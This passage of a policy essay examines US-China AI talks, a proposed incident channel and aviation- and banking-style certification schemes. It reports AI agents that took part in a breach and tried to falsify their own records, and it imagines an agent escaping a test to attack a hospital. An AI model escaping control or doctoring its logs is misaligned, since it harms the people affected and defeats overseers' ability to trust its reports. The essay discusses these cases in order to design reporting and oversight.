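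Military contacts between the US and China have improved recently. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai two weeks later. They are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the US administration have slowed that work.

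### What the two governments have said about AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but they set up no way to verify it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the next round of talks, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI. It says the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed.

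Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw those talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised discussion of security risks. A government that values talks mainly for their effect on the relationship is more likely to suspend them when the relationship worsens.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). The leaders then approved a dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington.

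*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House said the two countries had "established" a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence and would talk again "by November 2026". China's State Council described an agreement "on the establishment of" a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both said the countries had agreed to establish a channel for incidents, which does not mean that one exists yet.

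*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House claim that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is harmless as long as Washington uses the term for AI in general. But superintelligence in the strict sense doesn't exist yet, so a later administration that read the term that way would have nothing to report.

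Neither text specifies which incidents count, how soon a government must report one, or which office should answer. The annex to the 1963 memorandum, by contrast, set out the hotline's routes and equipment.

### Whether they have met, and whether the channel works

The United States and China have held at least one session of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September. The White House's phrase "next exchange" also implies an earlier meeting, although Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first.

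*中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, said the governments had set a second session for 27 November. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the date, and neither government appears to have published an account of the session by early December.

Chinese negotiators apparently wanted that session to deal with practical details. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the questions as which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents governments must report and how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report. A penalty for not reporting would go well beyond the 1963 hotline, which required neither side to send anything.

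In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, reports him saying that the countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly. His reported wording suggests the channel was not yet working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. No one has publicly reported a message or test on the channel.

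### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. No written statement includes the understanding on military AI that followed, so the account of it comes from what Bessent told CNBC the next day. His descriptions of it differed. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a person.

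These are very different rules. Some warships already have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The first rule would seem to forbid this, and the second would allow it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. China's foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems.

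Even a clear rule might not prevent the most likely mistakes. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to examine a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. The Pentagon would not comment. If the story is accurate, people were involved throughout but believed the chatbot until someone checked its evidence.

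Huxiu suggests this scare led to the incident channel, because CNN published its report two days before the September talks. But the two leaders had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and neither government has linked the channel to the ship.

### An escaped agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese hospital group's computers. Appointments stop, and the group traces the intrusion to American servers.

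The hospital would tell its regulator. China's rules give operators of critical information infrastructure at most an hour to report serious incidents, so Beijing might know the same day. Washington might not know that soon, because the company first has to realise that the agent is its own, which took OpenAI about a week after the Hugging Face breach. The company then needs a reason to tell the federal government quickly. A California law passed in 2025 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

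The only officials publicly named for the dialogue are Bessent and He Lifeng, so for now one would probably have to call the other. It would be better to have technical staff on duty at all hours, as the hotline did, with authority to warn the other side before their own leaders agree on what to say. Paul Triolo told VOA that existing AI safety institutes could host such staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

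The American side would have to decide how much to disclose.

| What it could tell Beijing | How it would help | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent escaped and which internet addresses it used | The hospital could block it and search its records | Very little |
| That the company has shut it down, and when | Chinese technicians could check that the activity stopped | That an American company had lost control |
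| Which systems it entered | The hospital could find the damage | What the company had learned about Chinese networks |
| An unknown software flaw it used | Everyone could repair the flaw | A method that American spies might be using |
| The agent's complete records | They would be the best evidence of an accident | How the model works and what it can do |

The first message could include only the first two items. Investigators could settle the rest later.

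Beijing would still have to judge whether the agent's release was an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. The release would look more like an accident if the agent also broke into American systems, or took things of no use to a spy. If the caller shut the agent down at a time announced in advance, that would show the caller controlled it by then, but not that the release was accidental.

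Records would be better evidence, but VOA notes that the OpenAI agents tried to falsify theirs. Companies would therefore need to store the records where agents couldn't reach them. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators from both countries could later examine the relevant part and confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

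A simple calculation shows how much a prompt warning would tell Beijing. Suppose it starts out thinking that accident and attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to warn it within a day after 80% of accidents, and to send a false warning as cover in 20% of attacks. After a warning, the chance of an attack is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%.

If no warning comes, the chance of an attack is 80%. Suppose instead that American companies discover their own accidents so slowly that Washington can give prompt warning of only 30% of them. The chance of an attack is then 40% after a warning and about 53% after silence, so Beijing learns very little from the channel. These numbers are only illustrative, but an incident channel seems to depend on fast reporting at home. Without it, even a working channel could do harm if Beijing mistook an American company's ignorance for deliberate silence.

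If the agent had come from China, Beijing might have even less information to share. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the person running the agent could be anywhere.

### Talking first or limiting first

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue based partly on the two countries' military talks about encounters at sea. They think such talks last when they are regular and narrow in subject, and when both sides find them useful.

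Cold War history partly supports this view. The Incidents at Sea meetings lasted because each navy wanted to protect its own sailors, and the officers understood the problem better than their leaders did. Judged by that precedent, attaching the AI dialogue to trade talks is risky, since a quarrel over tariffs could end both. But the link also gives the dialogue senior officials whom both leaders trust.

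The opposing view is that a communication channel does not slow a race between rivals. The Soviet Union had roughly 100 land-based long-range missiles when the hotline opened and about 1,500 by 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the naval agreement and the missile limits in the same week, so they had not spent years practising the naval rules before they limited missiles. They limited missiles once their forces were closer to equal and their satellites could count launchers, and the United States and China have no such equality in chips.

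A channel could weaken the case for restraint, as in the seat-belt argument. If it made racing alone seem safer, each government in the assurance game would need more confidence in its rival before agreeing to pace. But incident reports could have the opposite effect by showing both governments how often AI systems escape control and so narrowing their disagreement about the danger.

Some useful measures fall between a hotline and a cap on training. Gilad Abiri, in an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments could also copy the naval agreement by banning tests that let agents reach hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems in the other country. Companies could give test agents an identifying code, much as captains signalled their intentions, and technical staff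 could review the year's incidents together. Neither country would have to give up any chips, and each would also protect its own hospitals. However, an agent that had escaped control might not show its code, so the rule would work only if companies also kept their tests properly sealed.

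## Civil aviation and banking standards

Governments that distrust each other still let in one another's airliners and allow their banks to trade. Each government regulates its own companies to a common standard, and others can restrict companies from a country that does this poorly. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has twice proposed governing AI this way. The method has worked best on countries that badly needed foreign markets, so it would be harder to apply to the United States and China.

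### From Chicago to national law

In late 1944 delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to write rules for air travel after the war. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an essay recommending aviation as a model for AI, describes a bitter dispute there. The Americans wanted their airlines to fly freely, while the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled this, and countries still negotiate landing rights in separate deals. The delegates found it easier to agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

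The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 members. Its standards fill 19 annexes to the convention. To change a standard, experts draft new wording, governments comment on it, and ICAO's 36-member Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect unless most members object. Each country then writes it into national law, and its own regulator enforces it on airlines.

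A government that can't or won't comply may opt out by telling ICAO how its rules differ. But under Article 33 of the convention, other countries have to recognise its aircraft and crew certificates only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum. They may refuse aircraft from a country that falls short.

### Audits and refusals

ICAO has audited governments' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors examine the national regulator, not the airlines, and check whether it has adequate laws and enough trained inspectors, and whether it fixes the problems it finds. If a regulator lets airlines operate despite a serious safety risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and tells other members.

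In 2015 ICAO found such a concern in Thailand, whose regulator had not properly checked airlines before licensing them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which blocked Thai airlines from starting new US services. Thailand set up a new regulator and checked its airlines again. ICAO lifted the concern in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

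The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970. It had a huge domestic network and could arrange foreign flights through bilateral deals, such as the one that let Aeroflot begin flying to New York in 1968. Other countries could build the system without the Soviet Union because a badly run Soviet airline mostly endangered its own passengers. Leaving China or the United States out of a similar system for AI would be less safe, because an agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in another.

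Russia showed in 2022 that a large country can also defy ICAO while remaining a member. After invading Ukraine, it kept hundreds of jets that its airlines had leased from foreign companies and put them on its own register, although many were still registered abroad. ICAO declared a significant safety concern, but Russian airlines kept flying the jets within Russia.

### Bank capital and the Basel Committee

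In June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt in the middle of a day's currency trading. Foreign banks had already paid it German marks and were still waiting for their dollars. Within months the central banks of the main Western economies had set up the Basel Committee to coordinate banking supervision. The committee was not created by treaty, and its decisions have no legal force. Regulators from 28 jurisdictions, now including China, agree on minimum rules and then adopt them at home.

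The Basel Committee's 1988 accord required international banks to hold capital, mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8% of their assets weighted by risk. A bank with $100 billion in ordinary business loans needed $8 billion in capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so a bank with $100 billion in mortgages needed $4 billion.

Japan's banks, then among the largest in the world, held less capital than American banks and could therefore lend more cheaply. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common capital rule of their own. Japanese banks might have had to meet that rule to do business in New York and London, and Japan agreed to terms later that year. Conditions on market access can therefore influence a country with a large home market, although Japan was also an American ally and its banks were expanding abroad.

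The European Union faced less pressure to comply with the Basel banking standards. In 2014 Basel reviewers rated its capital rules "materially non-compliant", but no major financial centre shut out Europe's banks, and the EU did not hurry to change the rules.

### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering and terrorist financing, began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7 group of rich democracies. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, then puts weak countries on a grey list and the worst on a black list. It does not send inspectors to banks, as Trager (2026) explains in *Foreign Affairs*.

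FATF members must require extra checks on transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that handles a risky customer badly can face billions in fines and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments. Many banks stop doing business in listed countries, so they do much of the enforcement out of self-interest. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

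FATF has not used its strongest penalty, blacklisting, against a major power. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The blacklist then consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, applied this approach to AI by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met its standards. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country and refuse to sell that country specialised chips. The organisation might also make both measures a condition of members' own certification, because otherwise a certified country could profit by trading with uncertified ones.

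An international body that certifies countries doesn't need to see each company's secrets. It also gives companies much less reason to move somewhere with weaker rules, since they would lose access to members' markets. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep a military project outside the system.

Trager has now returned to the idea with a more urgent plan. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but thinks governments could build a standards body within months. It would work as follows:

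1. Leaders or ministers create the body by a declaration, as the G7 created FATF.
2. Members agree on safety standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.
3. Each member writes the standards into national law.
4. The body examines those laws, certifies the countries that meet the standards and names those that don't. It also collects data from companies that supply computing power, and leading developers share information directly.
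5. Members may refuse AI products and services from companies whose supply chains run through a badly regulated country. They may also refuse to sell that country advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models.
6. The body updates its standards after new incidents, much as FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A country that did not meet the standards could therefore lose both customers and suppliers. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials.

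Trager says the body could easily verify that countries had adopted its standards, because laws are public. It would not need inspectors to learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. But a law doesn't show that companies obey it. ICAO's auditors examine how regulators work in practice, and since 2013 FATF has rated countries on results as well as laws. Data from cloud companies would help show whether AI companies comply, but some frontier developers own their data centres and would be reporting on themselves.

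Regroup Playbook proposes a less coercive "ICAO for AI". Governments would agree on safety and common technical rules in one forum and leave export controls and access to compute to separate deals, as the Chicago delegates did with landing rights. The United States and China could join without first settling their dispute over chips. However, the body would have to give up the penalty that Trager's plan depends on.

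### The bodies that exist or are forming

No international AI body could certify a country or close a market at the end of 2026. The table lists the main ones.

| Body | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Would set standards; enforcement undecided |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten at its founding, including the US and the EU | Joint testing and shared methods |
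| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Led by China and open to other countries | Coordination, as proposed in 2025 |

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was part of the planned Standards Authority, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had wanted federal oversight, but Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies are now going ahead without the government. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

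FINRA, the companies' model for the new authority, can fine or expel a broker. Expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers to belong. No law would require an AI developer to join the new authority, so a company that disliked its rules could leave and keep selling its products.

Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes Dario Amodei's proposal for AI regulation as modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for risks such as hacking and loss of control, and the government could block a release or fine the company a share of its revenue. An AI equivalent of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) would need national regulators of this kind, because ICAO itself has no power over airlines.

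The network of government AI institutes began in November 2024 with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes compare ways of testing models but can't use the network to block a model's release. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considered three groups that might write standards together: signatories of a declaration at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, a group including the United States and China, or institutes from all countries. The network most resembles the first option, since its founding members did not include China.

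The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and dialogue on AI in August 2025. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to that September's UN meetings, notes that the panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The panel can influence governments with evidence, but it can't require a company to test anything.

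China's World AI Cooperation Organization grew out of a proposal Li Qiang made in July 2025, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. Beijing said it would help countries share the benefits of AI and coordinate their rules and technical standards. The original proposal included no inspections or trade penalties. The organization could still affect a certification scheme if it wrote competing standards, because a country that failed one body's review could cite the other's approval.

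Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies may offer another way to start. The government wants to use it to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, and a leaders' declaration would be enough for Trager's first step. Trump's position makes American support unlikely, so Britain would probably have to begin with a smaller group.

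### OpenAI's common capability limits

OpenAI has also proposed that developers agree on when to stop. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that companies would not cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. OpenAI adopted the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence, in the strict sense, may surpass people. These limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

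The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a score that no developer's model could go below.

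Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that companies already calculate. A common measure would be useful because nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for extra caution but have no shared benchmark, according to The Korea Times. Companies would have to agree on how to calculate perplexity, though, because the score depends on how a model splits up text. If one model splits a text into 1,000 pieces and scores 16, and another splits it into 2,000 and scores 4, they predict the whole text equally well, because 16^1000 equals 4^2000. Developers could solve this by using the same test text and measuring the score per character.

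Later training is harder to account for. After a model has learned to predict text, a developer can train it to use tools and break into networks, which may make it much more dangerous without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations too, and would focus the first safety requirement on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. A company might also report a worse score than its model achieved, and OpenAI's statement doesn't say who would check.

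Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores over time, despite their commercial sensitivity, so its rivals can compare them with their own. Pachocki recognises that a company loses ground by slowing down alone. His proposal would still need Chinese developers to take part, or American companies could argue that they were only letting China catch up.

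### What aviation had that AI lacks

Aviation standards improved because investigators could usually find out why an aircraft crashed. After two British Comet jets broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, engineers put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. Designers everywhere could then build stronger cabins. METR's investigators reconstructed much of what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack, but nobody yet knows how to change training to reliably prevent the next model from doing something similar.

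This makes it hard to know what an AI standard should require. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) drew on 50 interviews with standards experts and concluded that traditional standards organisations should deal with well-understood problems and leave the newest technical questions to more specialised partners. Trager's dedicated body would fit that advice if it could hire enough people who understood frontier models. It could begin by requiring outside tests and incident reports, which don't depend on knowing exactly how to make a model safe.

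Aviation's reporting rules are worth copying even while the causes of AI failures remain uncertain. Pilots and airlines can report mistakes and near misses without fearing that regulators will use honest reports against them, though regulators still punish gross negligence. Regroup Playbook argues that similar protection would encourage AI laboratories to be more open. The protection would also have to limit how governments use the reports, since laboratories might otherwise fear that their disclosures would lead to new export controls.

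The United States and China have already worked together under ICAO's aviation rules. When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, China led the investigation because the crash happened there. American investigators took part because the aircraft was American, and they helped recover the cockpit recording in Washington. Three years later China had still not published a final report, and ICAO's rules could not force it to.

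It is harder to find an AI equivalent of the shared wish to fly across borders. An airline can't operate between Beijing and New York unless both governments accept its aircraft, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, where users have plenty of Chinese ones. Companies do want common rules across the countries where they sell, and Regroup Playbook cites an International Chamber of Commerce warning that differing national standards are already raising costs. That is a good reason for America's trading partners to agree on standards, but a weaker one for the United States and China to agree with each other. Their strongest common interest is avoiding damage from each other's accidents, which is closer to the delegates' shared dislike of bad weather than to the wish to fly across borders.

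### Whether closed markets could move Washington or Beijing

Suppose following the standards would cost a country as much as losing 30% of its AI sales. A country that made 80% of those sales in members' markets would comply, but one that made 20% there would not. If more of the second country's customers joined and the share rose to 40%, it would comply too. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why Trager expects the United States and China to join if their trading partners do.

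A government that sees AI as a source of military power will weigh that power as well as lost sales. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each country scored 5 for racing alone and 3 if both paced. Exclusion would have to lower the score for racing alone by more than 2 points before a country preferred to pace alongside its rival.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that outside pressure has already failed to move China. After Washington restricted advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year. This shows that China could find partial substitutes, but it is a limited test of Trager's plan. Certification would let China regain access to the chips by regulating AI safely, an offer the restrictions did not include. Beijing would have to believe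 that offer, which is difficult after years of changing American rules.

The threat to withhold technology is also weaker against China because the United States and its allies already withhold much of it. They could offer to relax those controls if China were certified. They could also threaten China's sales abroad, but anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, which never passes through customs. A ban on all goods made using AI would cover Chinese cars and phones, but it would harm importing countries more than most would accept.

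American companies may be more exposed because they sell AI services around the world. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to join the EU in admitting AI companies to their combined markets only if they accept testing before release and independent audits. A company could follow those rules even if its own government refused to join, much as a foreign bank follows local rules to open a branch in New York.

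These countries would have to stay united under pressure from Washington, which has threatened tariffs over foreign rules for American technology companies. They also have their own exporters to protect. Trager would have the Dutch withhold the machines made by ASML, a Dutch company, from countries that don't meet the standards. But The National reports that a new measure to restrict China's access to chips is meeting opposition in the Netherlands.
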